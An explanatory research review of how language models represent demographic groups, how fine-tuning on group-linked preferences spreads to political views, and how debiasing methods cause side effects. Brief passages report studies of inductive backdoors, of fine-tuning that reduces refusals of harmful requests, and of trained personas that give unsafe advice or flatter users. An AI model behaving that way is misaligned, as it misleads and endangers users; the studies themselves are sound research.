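When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Removing the feature lowered this to 46%, so the feature clearly contributed to the stereotype. Ahsan and Wallace then tested more realistic tasks, such as judging from notes whether a patient was at risk of a condition. The models gave different answers for Black and white patients with otherwise identical notes, but removing seven to nine race features barely reduced the difference. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, information about race is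 more spread out and mixed with medical concepts.

A feature can therefore have a large effect under steering but contribute little to bias in ordinary use. From the steering test alone, Ahsan and Wallace would have greatly overestimated the feature's role in realistic tasks.

### Accurate geometry with little effect on answers

A model can also represent groups accurately without using this information much. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The model's internal geometry matched real differences in opinion between American groups, but changing the group in the prompt hardly affected its answers.

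Robbani used 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Surveys by the Pew Research Center gave the real answers of each group. The method compares two tables of distances:

1. For every pair of groups, measure how far apart their survey answers are. The measure is the share of people who would have to change their answer, multiplied by how many steps they would have to move. If 20% of one group would have to move two steps to match the other, the distance is 0.4.
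2. Give the model a short description of each group, record its activations, and calculate the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of groups.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

For example, suppose the survey distances between groups A and B, B and C, and A and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model's distances are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.05. A and B are the closest pair in both lists, but the furthest pair is A and C in the survey and B and C in the model, so the rank correlation is 0.5. Unlike a probe that identifies each group separately, the method tests whether the groups are arranged correctly relative to each other.

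Robbani compared the survey with 1,089 locations in the model, most of them attention heads, the components that draw information from other words in the text. With so many locations, some will match the survey by chance. To measure how closely, Robbani shuffled the groups' labels 2,000 times and recorded the highest correlation among the heads each time. The cutoff for the top 5% of these correlations was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the pair of attributes. With the real labels, the highest correlation was above the cutoff for all six pairs.

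The best score is still an overestimate, because the search favours heads that scored well partly by chance. Robbani therefore chose the best head using some of the prompt wordings or groups and scored it on the others. The table shows the correlations before and after this correction. The last column shows how much the model's predicted answers changed when the prompt described a different group, as a percentage of the model's total error in predicting the survey.

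| Attributes | Best head | Corrected | Change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% |

Some of the match comes from the wording of the groups' labels. For example, descriptions of similar education levels use similar words. Accounting for this lowered the correlation for education and income from 0.67 to 0.35 in one head that Robbani examined closely, but most of the other correlations fell much less.

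In Robbani's main estimate, replacing the whole identity changed the predictions by less than 2% of their error. The figures in the table come from a second estimate, which used different questions and averaged 3.2%. The largest change was for race and ideology, where the internal geometry was among the least accurate. On one question, the real gap between two age groups was 11 percentage points, but switching the age in the prompt moved the prediction by only 1.7 points.

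Robbani's result appears to conflict with the exaggerated demographic differences that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found in simulated surveys. The most likely reason is that their study used much newer and larger models. Chat training alone doesn't explain the difference, because a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions changed its predictions by only 3.9% of its error. Robbani's result shows that a model's geometry can be accurate without affecting its answers, but it is not evidence that current chatbots ignore demographics.

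Robbani used activation patching to find where identity affected the answers, copying activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, one layer at a time. At layer 11, which Robbani had chosen in advance, only the effect for race and ideology remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was 42% as large as the effect of changing the whole identity in the prompt. The attributes with the most accurate geometry showed no significant effect after correction.

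Six pairs of attributes are too few to establish how geometry and causal effect are related in general. Patching a single layer could also miss information that the model stores in several layers. In most cases, the geometry was weaker when the prompt included a survey question, falling from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. A direction that a researcher finds in a short description of a user may be much less clear by the time the model gives advice.

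### When an audit stops at a probe

Probe scores can mislead an auditor in two ways. First, a probe may score well without having learned anything about the group. Robbani trained probes to predict each group's survey answers from the activations of a single head, and their predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own. But the probes had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. A baseline that used no information about the group and averaged the real answers of other groups came even closer, and the probes rarely ranked the groups correctly on a given question.

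The other problem is that the best direction for detecting an attribute may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference between the two groups' averages as the best direction for probing was.

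A small example shows why. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average for women's messages than for men's, while the second has the same average for both. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because both rise when a message is more formal. The best linear probe is proportional to

Σ⁻¹ × (difference between the averages) = Σ⁻¹ × (1, 0), which is proportional to (1, −0.8)

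Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. The probe subtracts 0.8 times the second number to cancel the effect of formality, which makes gender easier to detect. But steering along (1, −0.8) also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with gender. Steering along (1, 0), the difference between the averages, leaves the second number unchanged. If steering along a probe's direction has no effect on career advice, the auditor should try the difference between the averages before concluding that gender doesn't affect the advice.

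Suppose the share of male-typed recommendations is 20 percentage points higher for boxers than for dancers, and removing the gender direction from the activations reduces the gap to 8 points. If removing other directions has little effect, this suggests about 60% of the gap depends on the gender direction.

Steering along random directions of the same size serves as a control. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), steering against age stereotypes lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 0.030, while random directions changed it by 0.002 on average. Steering against religious stereotypes did no better than random directions, so without this control the result would have looked like a real effect.

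The auditor also needs to check whether steering changes answers unrelated to the stereotype. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias mainly suppressed stereotyped answers in models that had only learned to predict text, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in models with further training. In the career example, a smaller gap would mean little if the model also started recommending jobs that were not among the options.

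## Checking whether fine-tuning on one group-linked preference changes other views

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Unlike steering, it changes the model itself. If a model links a preference with a social group, training it to express that preference might also lead it to express other views associated with the group. Developers could easily miss this because they have little reason to check a model's politics after training it on sport or music.

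### The opposed pair

To test for this, a researcher trains a model on a narrow preference and then asks it about domains that the training data never mentioned. Comparing the result with the original model isn't enough, because almost any fine-tuning changes some answers. The researcher therefore trains a second copy on the opposite preference and keeps everything else the same. If a and b are the two copies' changes from the original model on some question, then

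shared change = (a + b) / 2

opposed change = (a − b) / 2

Suppose the original model rates its support for gun rights at 5 out of 9. A copy trained to like Southern US sports teams gives 7.2, and a copy trained to like coastal teams gives 6.8. The shared change, which is the average of the two shifts, is 2.0. The opposed change, which is half the difference between them, is 0.2. A researcher who trained only the Southern copy would see a rise of 2.2 and could easily conclude that liking Southern teams had made the model conservative.

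### Sports teams and politics

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned from 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other from 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

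Both copies then answered nine questions on a scale from 0 to 9. Eight were about their support for gay marriage, abortion, immigration, gun rights, welfare spending, the immigration agency ICE and each of the two main parties, and one was about how big a problem climate change is. Terry chose the questions in advance and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers to each.

The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned copies spread their answers much more widely, and on some questions the centre of those answers moved by several points. Both copies often rated ICE 0, while the original model rated it 5, and occasionally rated gay marriage 1, while the original almost always rated it 9.

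However, the two copies gave similar answers to most questions, and neither leaned clearly liberal or conservative as predicted. Both moved towards supporting gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion rights, a liberal one. Without the coastal copy for comparison, the Southern copy's answers on guns and gay marriage could have been mistaken for evidence of a regional stereotype.

Terry suggests two other explanations for the changes. First, the copies may simply have learned to state opinions, since the original model tends to deny having personal beliefs and every training example gave a definite opinion. Second, the copies may have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual ratings, some explanations defended the number, but others contradicted it, were off-topic or said the model had meant a different number. The copies' explanations of ordinary ratings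 had similar problems, whereas the original model almost always justified its ratings coherently.

Random answers alone can shift an average. If 20% of a model's answers become random numbers from 0 to 9, an average rating of 9 falls to 8.1, whichever teams the model was trained to favor. Random answers would explain the lower ratings for gay marriage better than the ICE result, because they would not often be 0.

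Both training sets in the opposed pair portray an American sports fan, so any views the model associates with sports fans in general would appear in the change the two copies share. Terry's result therefore counts against a regional effect but doesn't show whether sport mattered. Testing that would take a third copy, trained on equally definite opinions about something not linked to any group, such as favourite numbers.

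Terry also trained each copy only once and does not report whether the copies learned the intended sports preferences. The paper does not list the coastal states either. If those states included Florida or Georgia, the two training sets overlapped, which would make the copies more alike.

### When narrow training did spread

The effects of other narrow training have also spread in a predictable direction, which researchers call "weird generalization". Terry cites a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a rubric for judging this effect. One condition is that the model answers questions about the current date or ruler as if the present were the 1800s. Dodging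 the question doesn't count, which helps distinguish a real change of identity from confusion.

The closest positive counterpart to the sports study used taste in music. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote two answers to each of 100 questions about music. One set expressed a preference for country music, and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. None of the answers mentioned parties, politicians or policies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then had a language model score the copies' answers on ten other topics from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing).

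The copy trained on country music moved right on all ten topics, by 0.11 to 0.32, and the other copy moved left on all ten, by 0.10 to 0.20. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the original model's answers were closest to the Greens' (86% agreement), while the country-music copy's were closest to those of the far-right AfD (89%).

Graham and colleagues ran the same test with left-leaning and right-leaning answers to economics questions and repeated both tests on Gemma, a smaller model. The table separates the average changes into shared and opposed parts. Positive numbers mean a move to the left.

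| Model and training data | Left-coded copy | Right-coded copy | Shared change | Opposed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, music | +0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, economics | +0.19 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B, music | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B, economics | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.02 | 0.06 |

In GPT-4.1, nearly all of the change was in opposite directions, unlike in the sports study. The effect of music was about one-sixth as large in Gemma. Gemma's results also show why a neutral training set is useful. Training on balanced answers to the economics questions moved the model 0.06 to the right, further than training on right-leaning answers did. The right-leaning copy's shift alone is therefore weak evidence of ideology, but the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning copies is still evidence of it.

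The country-music answers express some traditional moral attitudes along with musical taste. For example, the answer to a question about what to play for children recommends "lyrics that aren't filthy". The model may have generalised from these attitudes as well as from the link between country music and conservatives.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested whether political training affects a model's responses on political topics left out of the training data. They trained pairs of models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. They excluded all questions about one area, such as foreign policy, from training and tested the models only on that area.

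The two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers to about 40% of the questions in the areas left out of training, and the differences followed party lines in all five runs. In Mistral, the effect was consistent mainly for economics and welfare, while in GPT-OSS its direction varied with the topic and the prompt. Because the training was openly political, these results show that views can spread from one political topic to another, but they don't show that training on a cultural preference can change political views.

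Training on a group's preferences does not always have wider effects. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models trained on women's feedback about toxicity produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, but showed no significant change in emotional awareness. Training on liberal or white raters' feedback about emotional awareness did not significantly affect toxicity. The study measured only these two qualities, so it could have missed changes in others.

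### Why music spread and sport did not

The number of examples can't explain the difference, since both the sports and music studies trained each copy on about 100 examples, with four passes through them. The amount of training can still matter within a single setup. When Törnberg and colleagues raised the number of simulated users giving feedback on each question from 10 to 50, a pair of small models disagreed on 33% of new questions, up from 21%, though they ran each condition only once.

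The strength of the cue is a more likely explanation. A 19th-century bird name is clear evidence of its period, but a sports team is weak evidence of someone's politics, and it had only a modest political effect in the study that compared refusals across football teams. Graham and colleagues also trained copies on another contrast in musical taste, between a snobbish love of classical music and an openness to all music. The classical copy moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment, possibly because musical snobbery isn't clearly associated with either political side.

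The variety of cues could matter too. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post, proposes that a model in effect weighs one broad identity against several narrow habits. The broad identity starts out less likely, but it can explain many kinds of evidence at once.

In an invented example, a broad identity has a prior probability of 0.001 and produces each of its typical preferences with probability 0.9. Without that identity, each preference has to come from a separate habit, which has a prior probability of 0.05.

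| Kinds of preference in the training data | Broad identity | Separate habits | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00090 | 0.05 | Habits, by a factor of 56 |
| 2 | 0.00081 | 0.0025 | Habits, by a factor of 3 |
| 3 | 0.00073 | 0.000125 | Identity, by a factor of 6 |

Terry's 99 Southern answers all express one kind of preference, so a habit of naming Southern teams explains them well. The music answers are more varied, mixing genres, artists, memories and attitudes. But the bird names are also a single kind of cue, so variety can't always be necessary.

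The choice of model may matter as much as any of these. Terry used Qwen, while training on the music data had large effects in GPT-4.1 and smaller ones in Gemma. Training GPT-4.1 on the sports data and Qwen on the music data would show how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the model.

### A matrix of trained and measured traits

A test of one preference against nine questions can miss changes elsewhere. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more systematically, by inducing 24 traits in three models, one trait at a time, and scoring every resulting model on all 24. The results form a matrix with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured trait. The traits were behavioural, such as narcissism, cooperation and risk-taking, so the study is useful here for its method,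 not as evidence about social groups.

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait being measured. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds so that changes near 0 and 100 aren't compressed, then divided them by the standard deviation for that trait to put all the columns on a comparable scale. For example, if an answer's score rises from 50 to 75, its log-odds rise by about 1.09. If the standard deviation is 2, the change is 0.54.

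They used four methods to induce the traits, including instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on 50 answers. They excluded runs in which the intended trait barely moved, since those runs can't show how the trait spreads. In the remaining 237 runs, the average off-target effect was typically about a quarter of the intended effect (median ratio 0.27). This ratio ignores the direction of each change, so random variation also contributes to it.

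Much of the off-target change did not depend on the trained trait. Hunter and colleagues define "drift" as the average change in a measured trait across all runs that trained other traits. Drift alone had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the changes caused by fine-tuning. Whichever trait it targeted, fine-tuning tended to make Qwen3.5-9B refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Training on neutral data, designed to teach no particular trait, shifted traits about half as much as the typical off-target effect.

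Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards the version of the model from before chat training (correlation 0.88). This may be because almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the chat training. That could explain why both of Terry's copies began to state political opinions, although Terry did not test this explanation.

Drift also appeared in the models' activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured the direction in which each of 24 fine-tuning runs moved a Qwen model's average activations. A shared component made up about half the length of each direction, so all 276 pairs had a positive cosine similarity, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. After they removed this component, the directions for opposite traits were still no more opposed than random pairs. Similar directions in the Southern and coastal copies could therefore reflect drift rather than shared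 politics.

Correlations between traits in people only weakly predicted how training changed the models. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the matrix from research on human personality, and its predictions correlated at only 0.32 with the actual changes. Some predictions were in the wrong direction; for example, training for cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. The best predictor was how other models had changed after the same training (0.71). By analogy, a survey showing that country-music fans lean conservative may not help much in predicting what training on country music does to a model. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the unpredictability may be noise.

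### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

A persona, in this research, is a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering users. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to show one of these two personas in a single domain, then measured how often it appeared in others. They found a regular relationship between p(in), the rate in the trained domain, and p(out), the rate in another domain:

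Φ⁻¹(p(out)) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p(in))

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. If 50% of a model's medical advice is unsafe, the formula predicts that about 31% of its DIY advice will be unsafe. If the medical rate is 84%, the predicted DIY rate is about 50%.

Each pair of domains had its own line relating how much a model learned to how much the behaviour spread, and this line was roughly the same for most models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. For a model left out of the calculation, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers made the line less steep, so the behaviour spread less for the same amount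 of learning. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

These results show why a fair comparison needs copies that have learned their preferences equally well. If the Southern copy named a Southern team 95% of the time and the coastal copy named a coastal team only 60% of the time, a difference in their politics could reflect how much each had learned. It is unknown whether the same formula would apply, because liking a sports team and opposing abortion are different behaviours, not one behaviour in two domains like unsafe medical advice and unsafe DIY advice.

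The system prompt used in training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 120 models under different system prompts and tested each one under the others. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (r = 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). The sports and music examples had no system prompt, which favours wide spread, so system prompts probably don't explain why their results differed.

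To forecast these changes with less computation, you can put a few training examples in the original model's prompt. Graham and colleagues tried this with five economics answers. Left-leaning examples moved GPT-4.1's answers on other topics by about 0.15, compared with 0.19 after fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples hardly moved them, although fine-tuning on the same data moved them by 0.20. Fine-tuning may therefore change a model's answers on other topics even when examples in the prompt don't.

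### A minimum protocol

A study of whether a group-linked preference spreads needs at least four things:

1. **An opposed training set.** It should ask the same questions as the first set and match it in the number and length of answers. Before asking about other domains, the researcher should check that both copies learned their preferences about equally well.
2. **A neutral training set.** Its answers should be just as opinionated but have no link to a group. This shows how much of the change comes from learning to state opinions or from fine-tuning in general.
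3. **Coherence checks.** Mukherjee and colleagues discarded any test in which 25% or more of the answers were incoherent or severely repetitive. Multiple-choice options should also appear in both orders. In one test by Graham and colleagues, the right-wing option always came first, which inflated the right-leaning economics copy's shift from 0.27 to 0.38.
4. **Repeated runs.** If the opposed change were pure chance, it would have the predicted sign in all of four runs 1 time in 16, and in all of five runs 1 time in 32. Five pairs of runs are therefore the fewest that can pass the usual 5% threshold on direction alone, as they did in the study by Törnberg and colleagues.

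The repeated runs also show how much copies trained on the same data differ, a comparison that Törnberg and colleagues lacked. Repeating the sports study with three training sets and five runs of each would take 15 short training runs. If an opposed change had the predicted sign in every pair and was larger than the usual difference between copies trained on the same data, that would be good evidence that training on the preference had also changed other views.

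## Reducing one association without disturbing others

Training a model on one preference can change its answers on other subjects, and so can trying to reduce its bias. After a developer weakens the link between gender and jobs, a preference for boxing may still make the model more likely to choose carpentry, or the model's answers about race may change. The effect on race is a mitigation side effect, a change in a model's bias about one attribute caused by an attempt to reduce its bias about another.

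### Removing the gender direction

The simplest method subtracts a vector's component along the gender direction. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

w − (w·g)g

Suppose g is (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). Its projection w·g is 0.6, so the method subtracts (0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8), which has no gender component. Rescaling to length 1 then gives (0, 1).

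Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to the Google News vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differed only along the gender direction. Without this step, "babysit" would have stayed closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 she–he analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by less than half a point.

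Both the method and the analogy test depend on the same gender direction, so the test could miss bias that lies elsewhere. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for such bias in two ways. They took the 500 words that had leaned most female before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most male, and grouped them into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on a method by Zhao and others, who retrained GloVe vectors to concentrate gender information in one number that users could then drop.

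| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | Retraining: before | Retraining: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier identifies former lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on either test, so most of the gender information survived.

Adding three words to the two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let "hairdresser" be (0.8, 0.6), "carpenter" (−0.6, −0.8) and "mechanic" (−0.8, −0.6). The second number stands for something that tends to accompany gender in text, such as whether nearby words concern people or machines. Projection turns "nurse" and "hairdresser" into (0, 1), and "carpenter" and "mechanic" into (0, −1). The four words no longer have a gender component, but they still form the same two groups.

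Removing the gender direction also hardly changes how close most words are to each other. Across 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. For two occupations with that value, the direction contributes only about 0.006 (0.08 × 0.08) to their cosine similarity.

Some of the clustering reflects ordinary meaning. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful set of vectors would separate these topics. The results for professions are better evidence of a surviving stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. After debiasing, this count still correlated at 0.61 with the profession's original lean, compared with 0.75 before.

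For cross-domain spillover, these indirect links matter more than a word's closeness to "she" or "he". In Gonen and Goldberg's example, a program that learns from past hiring decisions could favour CVs with stereotypically male words even if none of those words had a gender component. Similarly, a mention of boxing could still lead a model to favour carpentry after a developer has removed the gender direction from both words.

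### Erasing everything that predicts gender

Later methods, known as concept erasure, try to remove all information a classifier could use to recover an attribute. INLP, from 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect gender, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this with new classifiers. LEACE, from 2023, finds a suitable projection in a single calculation and provably prevents linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that nonlinear classifiers can often still recover it.

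For example, suppose women's messages have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and men's have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so a logistic regression probe gives every message a 50% probability of coming from a woman. A classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets every message right, because the product is 1 for women and −1 for men.

Nonlinear erasure is meant to remove such patterns too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces one such method, Obliviator, which has unsupervised and supervised versions. The supervised version also uses labels for the vectors' intended task, such as identifying a profession, to determine what to preserve.

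Simai and colleagues propose a simpler method. An encoder turns each vector into an erased version, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the erased version and a gender label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the erased vector needs to carry everything except gender. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the erased vector and gender

A larger λ removes more gender information but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The dependence measure detects both linear and nonlinear relationships. If the reconstruction were perfect and the dependence zero, the erased vector would provably keep as much information as any gender-free vector could, though real training only approximates this.

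They tested the method on biographies of people in 28 professions. After erasure, they trained new classifiers to predict gender and profession. The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its two versions.

| Source of vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession, new method | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
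| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, gender accuracy was close to the guessing rate. The Llama vectors kept the most information about professions but also the most about gender.

Better methods can reduce this loss but can't eliminate it when profession and gender are related. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. If a classifier identified every job correctly, you could guess gender from its answers with 90% accuracy. If the vectors contain no information about gender, the classifier must answer "nurse" equally often for women and men, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. The proof by Simai and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that gender is independent of everything worth preserving. In their simulation, small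 departures from that assumption caused small losses.

These results apply to classifiers that take a model's vectors as input. A chatbot generates text from its activations, and replacing them with reconstructions at every word lets errors build up. Simai and colleagues instead keep the original activation and add only the difference between the decoder's outputs for two values of the attribute. They tested this mainly on toxic text from a Qwen model. At the strongest setting in their main comparison, toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.018, but perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 6.9. The text also strayed further from the prompt's topic.

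### When one bias falls and another rises

Anthropic found that steering a gender feature can also change age bias. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for such side effects more widely in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* They applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each time, they targeted gender, race, religion or profession and tested for bias on all four.

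Their test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations, one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype and one unrelated. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped continuation to the contradicting one, so 50 means no overall preference. The coherence score (LMS) is the percentage on which it prefers at least one of these to the unrelated continuation. The combined score is

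LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers coherence to 78, the combined score falls to 78 × 45 / 50 = 70.2.

The combined score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 runs. For the other attributes, it fell significantly in 31.5% of the 480 tests. Attempts to reduce racial bias lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points on average and the score for race itself by 1.7.

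Many of these attempts failed at their main task, as the share of runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell shows:

| Technique | Runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|
| Editing a small part of the weights | 72.5% |
| A prompt that asks for unbiased answers | 45.0% |
| Projection at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Projection at one layer | 35.0% |

A technique with no systematic effect would lower the score about half the time, so only weight editing did better than chance. It was also trained on StereoSet examples, which may have helped it on this benchmark. In one run, weight editing greatly reduced stereotyping on an untargeted attribute but also reduced coherence by more than 20%. A model that chooses continuations at random has no preference for stereotypes, so a lower stereotype score means little without the coherence score.

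Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the model's representations of different attributes. General damage to the model could also explain them, especially since smaller models lost more coherence. Projecting out random directions would help distinguish the two explanations. The results for religion, where side effects were largest in both directions, rest on only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

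Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a clearer case. They trained three models on 3,847 questions about gender using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They tested the models on gender and other attributes with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. In one question, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is "not answerable", while the clear version describes the teachers' experience and reviews, which determine the answer.

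The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points, for five of the attributes.

| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Mistral, clear | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, clear | Qwen, ambiguous | Qwen, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +10.8 | +29.6 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| Race and ethnicity | +6.6 | +25.5 | +11.6 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | +26.7 | −4.0 | +9.1 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
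| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | +33.2 | −5.6 | +12.6 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | −14.3 | +20.3 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. The falls for disability and sexual orientation were significant only in Llama. Averaging over ambiguous and unambiguous questions hides these losses. Llama's overall accuracy on physical appearance rose from 62.8% to 65.7%, although its accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 57.6% to 43.3%.

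Accuracy may have fallen because training made the models more willing to name a person, not because it made them more prejudiced about appearance. Naming a person helps when the evidence is clear and hurts when there is none. A stereotyped guess and its opposite also count equally as errors, so counting them separately would show whether the new errors followed stereotypes. The training and test questions had similar formats, so Paraschou and colleagues can't fully separate what the models learned about gender from what they learned about this type of question.

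Reducing one bias can also reduce others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that reducing gender and race bias in three small models also improved scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Part of this improvement could come from a general shift away from stereotyped answers. In TinyBERT, the smallest model, the overall score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which is below the neutral value of 50 but closer to it than before.

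### Removing gender and race features

A researcher can ablate selected features of a sparse autoencoder, setting their activity to zero, instead of ablating a whole direction. Shan and Mueller did this in Gemma-2-9B to test whether a model can lose a stereotype but still recognise demographic groups. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each with a gender or race, using the names to test recognition and the professions to test for stereotypes. They measured stereotyping by how far the labels for each profession were from an equal split between groups.

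They chose up to 100 features per layer, mainly by attribution or correlation. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change without a feature, and correlation measures how closely the feature's activity tracks a group. The table shows results for features selected on the name task, with the label written after each word.

| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Change in stereotyping of professions |
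|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender, by correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | −4.4% |
| Race, by attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race, by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race, on both lists | 94.9% → 95.1% | +96.0% |

In this format, the best race ablation cut stereotyping far more than any gender ablation, with a modest drop in accuracy. When the model had to write the label *before* the word, every race ablation increased racial stereotyping and made the model worse at recognising names. Gender ablations still tended to reduce gender stereotyping, but also lowered accuracy.

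Shan and Mueller conclude that racial stereotypes are more entangled with recognition than gender stereotypes. The label-first results support this, but the reversal also shows that a feature's role depends on the prompt. An ablation that reduces bias in one prompt format could therefore increase it in another.

The effects also varied by profession. The race ablation that worked best on average made the labels for engineers and developers more balanced, but those for janitors and carpenters less balanced. Effects on fluency varied too. That ablation raised the perplexity of the output by only 3.4%, while removing gender features selected on the profession task raised it by 70.5% and reduced stereotyping by just 3.5%.

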